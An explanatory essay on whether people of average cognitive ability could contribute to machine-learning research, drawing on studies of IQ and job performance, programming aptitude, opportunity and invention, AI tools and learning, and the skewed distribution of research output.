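Employers usually select for high ability, often without using an IQ test. In a Swedish study of 1,326 people, Bergman, Corovic and colleagues (2014) found that a master's degree was almost ten times as common among people with an IQ above 119 as among people of average IQ. Only 34% of the high-scoring men and 13% of the high-scoring women had one, which suggests a figure of 2% or 3% for the average group. An employer who requires a master's degree will therefore turn away nearly everybody of average ability, even for a simple job such as fixing web forms. The requirement also excludes many very able people, since a fifth of the high scorers had not finished a three-year high school.

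Unfortunately, a real floor can produce the same average as a filter like this. Suppose that programming had a strict floor at an IQ of 100 and that programmers were otherwise a random sample of everybody above it. Their average would be

100 + 15 × √(2/π) ≈ 112

which is almost exactly where developers are. So the average can't tell us whether people below 100 are unable to program or just rarely get the chance.

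The spread of scores could help show whether there is a floor, because a strict floor at 100 would reduce the standard deviation to about 9 points. The figure of 13 is much larger, but it is typical of all occupations and may not hold for developers. Psychologists who believe in floors, such as Arthur Jensen, have long pointed out that scores vary less in occupations with high averages. Wolfram found a moderate version of this pattern, with a correlation of −0.28 between an occupation's average and its spread. Earlier analyses of two American samples, including Hauser's, found little or no such pattern.

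The averages do rule out a strict floor of 115 for software development in general. If nobody below 115 could do the job, the average developer would score above 115, but the British average is 111, or 113 after correcting for noise. Some kinds of programming, such as making a training program run on thousands of chips, could still have a higher floor.

Research scientists are harder to place because there are fewer of them in these samples. A 2021 paper compared aerospace engineers and neurosurgeons with the general public and found almost no difference in ability. Wolfram thinks the result is probably an artefact, because the sample contained far too many people with degrees. He is probably right, since other studies consistently put engineers and doctors near the top. *Myths of the Meritocracy*, an older study of success in the United States, concluded more broadly that desirable jobs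 do not require superior ability. It is good evidence that well-paid work as a whole does not have a high minimum ability requirement, but most desirable jobs are nothing like designing a new training method.

### Ability and performance at work

Psychologists usually study how much cognitive ability matters for job performance by comparing workers' test scores with ratings from their supervisors. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (1998), which became the standard reference, put the correlation between general cognitive ability and job performance at 0.51. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), by Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, put it at 0.31. A correlation of 0 would mean that test scores don't help predict performance, and a correlation of 1 that they predict it perfectly.

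Most of the disagreement is about range restriction. A company that hires only high scorers ends up with employees whose scores are close together. Among those employees, the small differences in ability that remain have little effect compared with everything else that affects their work, so the correlation looks weaker than it would among all the applicants. The usual correction is

*r*_corrected = *ru* / √(1 + *r*²(*u*² − 1))

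where *r* is the correlation among employees and *u* is the spread of scores among applicants divided by the spread among employees. Suppose the correlation among employees is 0.20. If applicants' scores are 1.5 times as spread out, the corrected figure is 0.29. If they are only 1.1 times as spread out, it is 0.22.

Reviewers rarely know *u* for each study, so they must assume a value. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier reviewers had applied a large correction to many studies without good evidence that selection was strong. Defenders of the older estimate reply that the new one corrects too little. Someone in the middle of the population should be compared with all adults, who vary more in cognitive ability than the applicants for any skilled job. The relevant correlation is therefore probably somewhat higher than 0.31, if the relationship holds over that wider range.

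Even so, we can use 0.31 to see what a correlation of this size means. Take two trained workers with IQs of 100 and 124, a difference of 1.6 standard deviations. Their expected difference in performance is

0.31 × 1.6 ≈ 0.5 standard deviations

Performance also depends on many things besides ability. Among workers of equal ability, performance still varies with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.31²) ≈ 0.95, so the difference between the two workers has a standard deviation √2 times as large, about 1.34. The lower scorer does better whenever these other influences favor them by more than the expected gap of 0.5, which happens about 36% of the time if the influences follow a bell curve. With the older correlation of 0.51, the figure is about 25%.

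So an employer who always picked the higher scorer would be wrong in roughly a quarter to a third of such pairs. But the example assumes both people have finished their training and can do the job. It also assumes each extra IQ point adds the same amount of performance from 100 to 124, which would be false if the work required a minimum IQ of 110. And people with average scores who get into a demanding job probably got there because they are unusually persistent or already know the work well, so they may perform better than their scores predict. A random adult with the same IQ would not have those advantages.

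Research may also depend on ability more than the average job does. *g, Jobs, and Life* argues that higher general ability helps more as tasks become more complex. Schmidt and Hunter's figures fit this, with a correlation between ability and job performance of 0.58 for professional and managerial jobs and 0.23 for completely unskilled ones. At 0.58, a worker with an IQ of 100 would outperform one with an IQ of 124 about 21% of the time. Supervisors' ratings are a poor measure of research, because competent work on the wrong problem can be rated excellent.

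*Causes and Consequences of Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Course* (Hauser, 2010) reports that among people with the same amount of schooling, IQ has little influence on job performance, occupational standing or earnings. That would be very encouraging for an average human who already had a computer science degree, but less so for one who hadn't started, because ability also affects who gets through school. *Mental Ability and the Sources of Occupational Success* (Hauser, 1998) had already concluded that schooling was the main route by which ability affects careers. If the training is the hardest part of becoming a machine-learning engineer, studies of people who have completed it will miss most of the effect of ability.

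### Learning to program

For *Relating Natural Language Aptitude to Individual Differences in Learning Programming Languages*, Prat, Madhyastha and colleagues (2020) gave 36 beginners ten 45-minute lessons in Python, the main programming language of machine learning. They measured how fast each person learned, how well their programs worked and how much they knew at the end. Fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and working memory (keeping information in mind while using it) together explained 34% of the differences between people in these results. Aptitude for learning foreign languages explained another 17%, and skill with numbers only 2%.

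These results suggest that general ability matters a good deal to beginners, probably more than it matters to the performance of trained workers. They also suggest that being bad at arithmetic is a poor reason to give up on programming. But 36 people is a very small sample for comparing so many influences, and seven and a half hours of lessons cover only the basics. The study can't show whether people who start slowly end up less skilled or just take longer to learn, so it can't establish whether programming requires a minimum level of ability.

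Scores on reasoning tests may also partly reflect programming experience. *The Cognitive Benefits of Learning Computer Programming* (Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez Viveros, 2019) combined 105 studies and found that people who learned to program also improved on other mental tasks, by about half a standard deviation on average. So when a study of experienced programmers finds that the better ones reason better, programming may have caused some of that advantage.

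Many computer science teachers have believed that some students can learn to program and others never will, so that a graph of their marks has two humps. *The Camel Has Two Humps*, a draft paper that Saeed Dehnadi and Richard Bornat circulated in 2006, claimed that a short test could tell the two groups apart before the first lesson. The test asked people who had never programmed what a few simple instructions would do. For example, if *a* is 10 and *b* is 20, what are their values after the instruction "a = b"? (In most languages both become 20.) A beginner could get this wrong and still do well on the test by applying the same rule to every question. Dehnadi and Bornat thought that people who kept changing their rule would fail the course.

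Bornat withdrew the claim in 2014 in *Camels and Humps: A Retraction*, saying that he and Dehnadi had not found a test of programming aptitude. By then the draft had circulated for eight years, and many people had cited it as proof that most of the population can't learn to code.

Grade distributions with two humps are also hard to find. In *Evidence That Computer Science Grades Are Not Bimodal*, Patitsas, Berlin and colleagues (2016) analysed 778 sets of final marks from computer science courses at a large university. A statistical test found more than one hump in only 5.8% of them. The researchers then showed ambiguous graphs to 53 computer science professors. The professors were more likely to see two humps if they had just been reminded that computing marks are supposed to have them, or if they believed that some students are born better suited to the subject.

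This is strong evidence against a sharp division among students who enrol in computer science. It is weaker evidence about the average adult, because university students are a selected group and the weakest often drop out before the final exam. A single hump is also compatible with large differences in ability. It means only that there is no obvious point at which people stop being able to learn.

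### The mathematics

How much mathematics machine-learning work requires depends on the task. Labelling pictures requires none, filtering data mostly requires counting and percentages, and testing a model or comparing two training runs requires first-year university statistics. Chen (2018), then a computer science student at Stanford, talked to engineers, researchers and teachers about the mathematics they used. He concluded that building machine-learning products involves a lot of heavy work that doesn't require a deep mathematical background, such as building the pipeline that carries data to the model.

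Calculus comes in once someone needs to understand how a model learns. Imagine a tiny model with a single weight, *w*, which multiplies its input by *w* to make a prediction. The input is 2, the right answer is 5 and *w* starts at 1, so the model predicts 2. If we measure the error by squaring the difference, it is (2 − 5)² = 9. The training program needs to know how the error changes as *w* changes, which the chain rule of calculus gives as

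2 × (2*w* − 5) × 2 = −12

The negative sign means increasing *w* would reduce the error. With a learning rate of 0.05, the program adds 0.05 × 12 = 0.6 to *w*. The new prediction is 3.2, and the error falls from 9 to 3.24. Training a large language model repeats a more elaborate version of this step for billions of weights at once.

Software calculates the derivatives automatically, so an engineer can train a model without doing this calculation. Understanding it becomes useful when something goes wrong. Chen gives the example of a common component called a ReLU, which passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. When its input is negative, a small change to the input doesn't change the output, so the derivative is zero and the weights before it receive no correction through that unit. An engineer who understands this has a good first guess when part of a network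 stops learning, and may avoid spending days changing settings at random.

To read research papers and build new models, a person needs more of the same kind of mathematics. Skycak lists all of high-school algebra, a lot of single-variable calculus, linear algebra, probability and statistics, and a little multivariable calculus. Large parts of a normal mathematics degree hardly come up, so a student must know how to calculate a gradient, for instance, but can skip Stokes' theorem. Skycak classes all of this as undergraduate mathematics, and says that only some theorists, seeking a general explanation of why deep learning works, use anything more advanced. Much of the difficulty in reading a paper comes from not recognising familiar ideas in unfamiliar notation. In his example, an intimidating equation from a well-known paper on generating images is just the average squared difference between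 two quantities, much like the error in the tiny model above.

Skycak estimates that someone who already knows single-variable calculus could learn the rest of the mathematics in about 70 hours on the website he helped to build, or less than six months at three hours a week. He has an interest in making it sound manageable, and most adults would have to start much further back. He calls this stage make-or-break for most people, and admits that the material looks modest to someone with a mathematics degree but is "a gigantic mountain" to the general population.

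Chen is more optimistic about who can learn the mathematics. He says that people who are good at it have simply practised a lot, and that a student's mindset predicts success better than innate ability does. Practice matters, but the engineers and researchers he consulted had all got through the mathematics themselves, so their experience doesn't show how many other people would have failed after the same amount of practice. Still, he thinks that major advances in research need deep mathematical maturity, which comes from thousands of hours of being stuck, asking questions and looking at problems from new angles.

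Some people with an IQ of 100 are considerably better or worse at mathematics than that score suggests. *More than General Intelligence* (Edwards and DeYoung, 2026) analysed ten tests taken by two large samples of young Americans, and separated general ability from more specific strengths. Engineers and computer scientists tended to be better at mathematics, relative to verbal tasks, than their general ability would predict. Specific abilities together mattered between 30% and 57% as much as general ability for education, income and occupational status. However, the mathematical factor was not very consistent between the two samples, and a test of high-school mathematics partly measures what school someone went to.

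None of these studies took a representative sample of adults, taught them machine learning for several years and gave them research to do. Such an experiment would be expensive, and its results would be hard to interpret. Many people would leave because they were bored or needed to earn money, and the researchers would have to separate them from people who had tried hard and couldn't do it. They would also have to decide when to stop teaching, because someone who couldn't debug a training run after two years might manage it after four.

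## Training, opportunity and AI tools as limits on who contributes

Ability may not be the main reason so few people work in machine learning. Many people leave school without the mathematics the field requires, and most never meet anyone who does research. Time is also a limit. If the training takes 2,000 hours, a full-time student could finish in about a year, but someone with a job, children and five free hours a week would need almost eight years.

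If opportunity is the main limit, people of equal ability should do very different things depending on where and how they grew up. Economists have tested this by studying inventors and mathematicians, whose patents and papers are public.

### Who becomes an inventor

*Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (Bell, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) linked patents to tax records and found that children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes. In New York City, children who did well on mathematics tests at about age eight were more likely to become inventors, but these scores explained less than a third of the gap in invention rates between richer and poorer children.

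Bell and colleagues think much of the rest is due to exposure, meaning whether a child grows up around people who invent things. Among children whose families moved to an inventive area, those who moved at a younger age were more likely to become inventors. They also tended to invent in the same fields as the adults around them, so a child who grew up near computer inventors was more likely to patent something in computing. Girls were more likely to invent in a field if women nearby did, and male inventors didn't have the same effect on them. Better schools or cleverer parents would probably raise a child's chances in many fields at once, so these field-specific effects are good evidence for exposure.

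Finland has low income inequality and free university education. In *Parental Education and Invention*, Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2023) studied 1.45 million Finns, of whom 9,844 had invented something by 2013. They were surprised to find that children of high-income parents were again about ten times as likely to become inventors as children of the poorest parents. Most of the link with income disappeared when the economists compared people whose parents had similar educations.

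Educated parents may pass on genes as well as advantages, so this comparison alone doesn't separate ability from opportunity. Aghion and colleagues therefore looked at how far each parent had lived from a university at age 19. Living near one makes a degree more likely, and the decisions about where to open new Finnish universities involved a good deal of chance. If distance affects children only through their parents' education, any difference it makes to how often the children invent must come from that education rather than from genes. The economists found that having a parent with a master's degree had a large effect, and they got similar results for a group of men whose IQ scores they had from military service. The assumption about distance may not hold, because towns near universities may also offer children better jobs and more inventors to meet. The economists controlled for many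 features of the towns, but they can't rule this out completely.

Around 1970, Finland began moving all children into comprehensive schools, replacing a system that sorted them into separate tracks. Aghion and colleagues found that parents' education had a much weaker effect on who became an inventor after the reform. The reform is especially relevant here because it changed the schooling of whole age groups, including children who would not have volunteered for extra teaching.

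Finnish men were also eight times as likely as women to be inventors (1.2% against 0.15%). Men and women have about the same average IQ. Men's scores vary slightly more, but that difference is far too small to produce an eightfold gap, so most of the gap must come from something other than general ability.

### Mathematics olympiad contestants

Machine-learning research is probably closer to mathematics than to the work behind the average patent. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed all 4,710 people whose last appearance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high-school students, was between 1981 and 2000. Their average score on the six equally weighted problems was 16 out of 42, with a standard deviation of 11.

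Differences in score predicted careers even among these exceptional teenagers. Among contestants from the same country and year, each extra point was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of getting a doctorate in mathematics, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. Someone who scored one standard deviation higher would therefore publish about a third more and receive about 60% more citations. Points on the hardest problems predicted later success better than points on the easy ones. Gold medallists were fifty times as likely as people with doctorates from the ten top-ranked departments to win a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics.

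The country they came from mattered about as much. At the same score, contestants from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to get a doctorate than those from high-income countries. They produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations. If we divide the gap in publications by the gain per point, we get

0.34 / 0.026 ≈ 13 points

so a contestant from a low-income country would have needed roughly 13 more points to be expected to publish as much as one from a rich country. The same sum for citations also gives 13.

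Some of this gap may reflect interests instead of opportunity. Agarwal and Gaule suggest that contestants in poorer countries may care less about mathematics for its own sake and more about using a medal to get into a university. Some may have trained harder for the competition, in which case they would have lower ability than others with the same score. But the comparison leaves out everybody who never reached the olympiad. High-income countries have about 15% of the world's population and supplied 48% of the contestants, and they are very unlikely to have half of the world's mathematical talent.

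"Talent" here means skill at solving problems as a teenager. Practice improves that skill, so the link between scores and careers isn't purely a result of innate ability. The link is weaker for broader measures of ability. An earlier Finnish study, *The Social Origins of Inventors* (2017), found that men with higher scores on the army's visual puzzles were more likely to become inventors, but Agarwal and Gaule call the correlation relatively weak.

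These studies are strong evidence that many able people never get the chance to do research, but much weaker evidence that people of average ability could do it. If a poor child with excellent mathematics scores never becomes an inventor, the world loses a contribution from someone far above average. Lack of opportunity might also have held back a person with an IQ of 100, but these results don't show what that person would have done with more opportunity.

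### Entry without a doctorate

Some ways into machine learning require little money and no doctorate. The teachers of one free online course claim that someone with a year of coding experience can become an effective deep-learning practitioner in about 70 hours. They think students should build working models first and learn the theory when they need it. One of them, who has a doctorate in mathematics, found it less helpful for building practical models than people expect.

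The claim is believable for some kinds of work. A programmer at a timber company could probably learn in 70 hours to train a model that spots cracks in photographs of planks. But such work mostly involves adapting methods and models that other people have developed, and it doesn't make general-purpose models more capable. Students also need to be able to code before they start, which rules out most adults.

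Residencies and fellowships, such as the Anthropic Fellows Program, are a more direct route to a leading AI company. Companies that publish what their fellows went on to do rarely say how many people applied, so outsiders can't tell how hard it is to get in.

Open competitions have no admissions process. In 2024 Keller Jordan, a researcher without a doctorate, started a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight chips. Entrants cut the time from 45 minutes to under three. During the contest, Jordan and his collaborators developed Muon, a new method for updating a model's weights. OpenAI hired him soon afterwards. The Chinese company Moonshot AI later used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion weights.

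Compute was not much of an obstacle in this contest. Eight chips running for three minutes use 0.4 chip-hours, which costs $1.20 if a chip rents for $3 an hour. Someone could test 300 ideas for $360. But an independent researcher can't afford to find out whether an improvement still works in a model thousands of times larger. Testing Muon at larger scale required somebody with a lot more money to take an interest in it.

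Success stories like these are weak evidence that anyone can do the same. The people who enter such contests or finish such courses chose to, partly because they already had reason to think they would be good at it. If 1,000 people start a course, 100 finish and 60 of those get jobs in machine learning, the organisers can truthfully advertise a 60% success rate, even though only 6% of those who started got a job. Even the 6% is a poor guide to how the average adult would do, because the average adult never thought of signing up.

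### Whether AI tools help weaker workers most

A beginner with an AI assistant can ask what an error message means at any hour, or have an equation explained repeatedly without embarrassment. If such help replaces some of the ability that the work used to require, AI tools may have lowered the minimum ability needed to contribute.

The best-known evidence that weaker workers gain most from AI tools comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) covers about 5,000 support workers at a software company that introduced an AI assistant gradually, which allowed the economists to compare workers who had it with those who didn't yet. The assistant suggested replies during text chats with customers. It increased the number of problems workers solved per hour by 15% on average, and by about 30% for new and less skilled workers. The best workers became only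 slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little. When a technical fault made the assistant unavailable, workers who had used it still did better than before they had it, so they had probably learned from its suggestions.

Programmers show a similar pattern. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (2025), Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined the results of trials at three companies, which included nearly 5,000 developers. Developers completed 26% more tasks if they had access to an AI tool that suggested code, and less experienced developers tended to gain more.

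In both cases the tool was repeating what skilled people had already done many times. The support assistant was trained on old conversations, and its suggestions helped new workers pick up some of the best workers' habits. Similar benefits should carry over to routine skilled work in machine learning, such as loading a dataset or fixing a common bug, but probably much less to problems that nobody has solved before.

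AI advice can hurt weaker performers when they have to judge it themselves. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2023), Otis, Clarke and colleagues studied 640 Kenyan business owners and gave some of them an AI adviser. With the adviser, owners whose businesses had been doing well improved their results by about 15%, while those whose businesses had been doing badly did about 8% worse, though both estimates are uncertain. Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice. The difference in results came from which suggestions they chose and how they carried them out. Choosing among plausible suggestions is also a large part of research.

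For a few months, people also cited a 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He claimed that an AI tool had nearly doubled the output of the best materials scientists at a large company and barely helped the weakest third. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings, so the paper should not be used as evidence for either side.

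Experienced programmers don't always gain from AI tools either. In a trial METR published in 2025, 16 developers working on software they knew well took 19% longer over tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. The tools have improved a lot since then. When METR tried to repeat the trial, the results suggested a speed-up, but they were hard to trust because some developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

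### Learning with an AI assistant

Getting more done with AI is different from learning more. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 mostly junior software engineers who had used Python at least weekly for a year. The engineers had to write programs with an unfamiliar library, a collection of ready-made code for handling several tasks at once. The researchers gave an AI assistant to a randomly chosen half of the engineers, then tested everyone on what they had learned.

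Engineers with the assistant averaged about 50% on the test, and those without it about 67%. The engineers with the assistant were worse at explaining the ideas, reading code and finding bugs. They also didn't finish significantly faster on average, partly because some spent a lot of time writing questions to the assistant. Anthropic, which published the trial, sells a coding assistant, so it had no obvious interest in finding this.

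The result depended heavily on how people used the tool. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Study* (2026), engineers who mainly asked conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had the assistant write the code scored below 40%. The researchers didn't assign people to these habits, though. Engineers who asked conceptual questions may have been more curious or known more to begin with, so telling others to do the same might help less than the gap suggests. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, those who delegated everything saved some time but learned less.

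The participants were already working programmers, and the trial covered a single session. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran a longer experiment on a less selected group, almost a thousand high-school students in Turkey (*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, 2024). Students who could ask an ordinary chatbot for help did 48% better on mathematics practice problems than students with no chatbot, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took without one. Students whose chatbot gave hints written with teachers' help instead of full answers did 127% better in practice, and on the exam they did about the same as students who had never had a chatbot.

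An AI tool can help someone of average ability with today's task while making them less likely to ever manage without it. Hints seem to avoid most of the harm, but the Turkish students who had them didn't do better in the exam either. These trials give little evidence that AI tutors will bring many more people up to the level of a research engineer, although better tutors used for several years might do more.

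### A novice with a coding agent

A 2026 coding agent does much more than the assistants in those trials. It can write a whole program, run it, read the error messages and try again. There is little direct evidence about what novices achieve with such agents in machine-learning projects, so what follows is partly inferred from how the agents work and from the studies of learning.

Someone who can't program could probably get an AI agent to repeat the learning-rate experiment, in which an engineer trains five small models with each of two settings. The agent can write the scripts, start the ten runs, restart any that crash and calculate whether the difference in results between the settings is larger than chance would explain. In 2020 a beginner might have needed months of study to run this experiment.

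The novice would have more trouble knowing whether to believe the result. Suppose they ask the agent to keep trying settings until something works, and it tries twenty that make no real difference. If each has a 5% chance of passing the statistical test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

An agent may well point this out, particularly if asked to look for mistakes. But a novice who has never heard of the problem may not ask, and can't easily tell a correct warning from an unnecessary one. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the engineers who used AI were worse at finding bugs in code they had just written. A person who never learned to read code would find this even harder.

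It is also unclear how much of the result would be due to the novice. If anybody could have typed the same request, a company with access to the agent loses nothing by leaving the novice out. As agents do more of the work, an average human can produce something useful more easily, but will find it harder to add anything the company wouldn't have had without them.

The novice adds more if they have knowledge that the agent lacks. Imagine that a nurse with no training in computing asks an agent to build a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, and the agent reports that the model is 98% accurate. The nurse knows that her hospital X-rays the sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, which produces slightly different images. She suspects that the model has learned to recognise the machine, and asks the agent to test it on portable X-rays alone. If accuracy falls sharply, she has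 found a serious fault without reading any code. If a developer adds her test to those it uses for its general-purpose models, she may also help make those models more capable.

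## How widely researchers differ in ability and output

How much an average human's work would matter depends partly on how much everybody else produces. If the best researchers produce three times as much as ordinary ones, the ordinary ones still do much of the work. If the best produce three hundred times as much, an average human's contribution could be real but too small to notice.

### Ability, output and recognition

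Claims about how much researchers differ often mix up ability, output and recognition, which have very different distributions.

Ability scores follow a bell curve because test makers rank people by how many questions they got right, then assign scores that fit the curve. Its shape is therefore a convention rather than a discovery about minds. If psychologists recorded how many minutes the same people took to solve a hard puzzle, the graph might be very lopsided.

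Output such as papers, patents or finished programs usually has a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that a few people produce a large share of the total. Recognition is even more uneven. *How Popular Is Your Paper?* (1998), by the physicist Sidney Redner, covers 783,339 scientific papers published in 1981. By 1997, nearly half had no citations, and 64 had more than 1,000 each.

Small differences in researchers' ability can lead to large differences in their output. A researcher with a hundred times as many citations as a colleague isn't a hundred times as able, and may not have produced a hundred times as much useful work.

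### How small advantages multiply

In 1957 the physicist William Shockley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, reported that most researchers at large laboratories produced few papers and patents, while a handful produced a great many. He later became notorious for promoting eugenics, but his explanation of this pattern doesn't depend on those views.

As *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers* recounts, Shockley treated a paper as a series of eight hurdles. A researcher has to think of a good problem, be able to work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, know when to stop and write up, write adequately, learn from criticism, submit the paper, and persist with the changes a journal asks for. Failing at any one of these means no paper, so Shockley multiplied the factors instead of adding them. Someone who is 50% better than a typical colleague at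 all eight will produce

1.5⁸ ≈ 26

times as much. It works in the other direction too. Someone who is 20% worse at each hurdle will produce 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17 times as much, or about a sixth of the typical output.

Multiplying factors like these produces a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of output follows a bell curve and output itself has a long upper tail. The tail is much longer if the same people tend to be good at every skill. Suppose one researcher in twenty is at least 50% better than typical at any given skill. If the eight skills are unrelated, only about one researcher in 600,000 will produce at least 26 times the typical amount. If the skills have a correlation of 0.3, about one in 240 will. General cognitive ability, hard work or a good supervisor could cause such a correlation.

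The model fits the data, but this is weak evidence for the model because many other processes also produce a long tail. For example, readers of the post suggested that early success attracts more money and better colleagues, which lead to more success.

In Shockley's model, a researcher who never thinks of a good problem produces almost nothing. That may be true of somebody working alone, but in a team a colleague can supply the problem. The contractors who rated InstructGPT's answers would have scored close to zero on several of Shockley's hurdles, but they still contributed because other people cleared those hurdles for them. The model is therefore much less discouraging for an average human who joins a well-organised group than for one who wants to do independent research.

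### Whether more ability keeps helping

The best evidence that differences in ability still matter among very able people comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which began in the United States in 1971. Some people believe instead that ability stops mattering above a certain level, often put at an IQ of about 120, and that persistence and creativity decide the rest. SMPY's researchers gave the SAT, a college entrance exam meant for 17-year-olds, to 12- and 13-year-olds in the top 1% for their age. Most of these children would have got nearly full marks on a test designed for their own age group, which would have hidden the differences between them.

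The top 1% begins at an IQ of about 135. If a group were spread evenly by rank through that 1%, its lowest quarter would score from 135 to about 136.5 and its highest quarter above 142. These differences seem small, but Lubinski and Benbow (2021), who direct the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), report in *Intellectual Precocity* that more than 25 years later the top quarter of its participants were far ahead of the bottom quarter in doctorates, patents, publications and high incomes.

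One analysis sorted 2,385 participants by their mathematics scores alone. The odds ratio between the top and bottom quarters was 2.7 for a doctorate of any kind, 6.1 for a patent and 18.2 for a doctorate in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome, p/(1 − p), and can make a difference sound larger than it is in the underlying rates. If 20% of the bottom quarter had a doctorate, their odds would be 0.25. Multiplying by 2.7 gives the top quarter odds of 0.675, or a rate of about 40%, which is twice as high but still less than half.

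Absolute rates are easier to interpret. The table shows what happened to people in SMPY and a separate Duke University talent search who scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematics or verbal reasoning before age 13.

| Outcome | General population | Top 1 in 10,000, SMPY | Top 1 in 10,000, Duke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | under 2% | 44% | 37% |
| At least one patent | about 1% | 15% | 9% |
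| At least one peer-reviewed publication | under 1% in science | 24% | 39% |

These people were far more likely than the average adult to become researchers, yet most never published a scientific paper. In the SMPY group, 7.5% had tenure at a research-intensive university, as did 4.3% of the Duke group. Lubinski, Benbow and Kell followed two groups of SMPY's less extreme participants, from the top 1%, into middle age and found that a similar share, 4.1%, had tenure at a major research university (*Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females Four Decades Later*, 2014). Together, those two groups had published 7,572 refereed articles and secured 681 patents.

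The degrees that high scorers earn at better universities don't fully explain the differences within the top 1%. Park, Lubinski and Benbow's *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (2008) tested this explanation with 1,586 participants. Among people whose highest degree was a bachelor's, those with higher scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. The same was true among people with master's degrees and among those with doctorates. However, high scorers may also have had more ambitious parents or better teachers before they were 13.

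SMPY's *Principal Publications on Key Topics* (2022) lists five papers under the heading "Ability Threshold Hypothesis: Falsified". All five come from the same research group and use overlapping samples, so they are weaker evidence than five independent studies would be. The participants were also American children who took part in talent searches, mostly in the 1970s and early 1980s. But Agarwal and Gaule found much the same pattern in olympiad contestants from many countries.

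By contrast, Schwartz argues in *Research Productivity and Publication Output* that intellectual traits don't help explain why some scholars publish more than others. The two findings may be compatible. Schwartz was writing about people who already had academic careers, so the range restriction that weakens the link between test scores and job performance would apply to them too. SMPY tested its participants before universities had selected among them.

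SMPY's findings bear on whether more ability stops helping above some level. They don show whether research requires a minimum level of ability, because nobody in the study scored anywhere near 100. Ability could keep helping all the way up whether or not people of average ability can do useful research.

Even among SMPY's participants, test scores left a lot unexplained. Of 563 who also took tests of spatial ability, 160 had a refereed publication or a patent by age 48. Mathematical, verbal and spatial scores together explained 18% of the variance in the kind of work these 160 had done, such as engineering or literature. As Lubinski and Benbow point out, this is noteworthy over a gap of 35 years, but the other 82% reflects interests, chance and other factors.

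### Counting papers

In *The Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity* (1926), the statistician Alfred Lotka counted papers by chemists and physicists. He found that the number of authors with *n* papers was roughly proportional to 1/*n*², which became known as Lotka's law. For every hundred authors with one paper, there were about 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten.

Lotka's inverse-square law of scientific productivity implies that about 61% of authors write only one paper. If nobody writes more than a hundred, the 6% who write ten or more produce about 45% of all papers. This distribution is heavily skewed, unlike measures of ability that follow a bell curve.

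Lotka's law reflects people's careers as much as their talent, because many of those who published one paper probably weren't trying to write a second. A student who publishes one paper and then becomes a teacher counts the same as a professor who published only one in thirty years of trying.

Ernest O'Boyle and Herman Aguinis argued in *The Best and the Rest* (2012) that heavy tails are usual across human performance. They collected 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. A power law, the family of curves that includes Lotka's, fitted 94% of the samples better than a bell curve did. If they are right, an organisation that treats its typical worker as the main source of its output is seriously mistaken.

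Fitting the data better than a bell curve is an easy test, though, because almost any lopsided curve would pass it. When Aguinis and other colleagues later compared more kinds of curve, those with a thinner upper tail than a power law usually fit better.

James Beck, Adam Beatty and Paul Sackett (2014) argued in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* that the way O'Boyle and Aguinis measured performance had created much of the lopsidedness. For example, O'Boyle and Aguinis counted only researchers' articles in the leading journals of each field and left out anyone who had none in those journals. If research skill follows a bell curve and only people far above average get into those journals, most of those people will be just good enough and a few will be much better. The sample will then be lopsided even though the whole population isn't. Beck and colleagues found that performance looked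 much closer to a bell curve when they measured several aspects of a job and included the full range of workers.

Which side is more relevant depends on the work. Engineers who keep a cluster running do many tasks each day, and supervisors' overall ratings of them would probably fall fairly close to a bell curve. Most researchers never invent a widely used training method, so counts of such inventions per researcher will always have a heavy tail, even if the underlying skill is spread much more evenly.

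### Luck and a stable personal factor

A long list of successes can come from skill or from many chances to be lucky. Roberta Sinatra, Dashun Wang and colleagues tried to separate the two in *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact* (2016), using the publication records of nearly 2,900 physicists with long careers.

They first looked at when each physicist published their most cited paper. It was equally likely to be any of their papers, from the first to the last. Scientists tend to have their biggest success fairly early, but according to this result that is only because they publish more papers then.

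If success were nothing but luck, everybody's papers would have the same average number of citations in the long run. They didn't, so the researchers proposed that the citations a paper receives in its first ten years equal

*Q* × *p*

where *Q* belongs to the scientist and stays the same for a whole career, and *p* is luck, drawn afresh for each paper from a distribution that is the same for everyone. A scientist with a high *Q* turns an equally lucky idea into a more cited paper.

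The researchers' estimates imply that moving up one standard deviation in *Q* multiplies a paper's citations by about 1.6, while moving up one standard deviation in luck multiplies them by about 2.6. If a physicist with a middling *Q* and one who is a standard deviation higher each publish a paper, the first physicist's paper will get more citations about 37% of the time. Over 28 papers each, which was a typical number, good and bad luck largely cancel out. The first physicist's papers will then do better on average only about 4% of the time. (The average here is a geometric one, which keeps a single huge success from dominating.)

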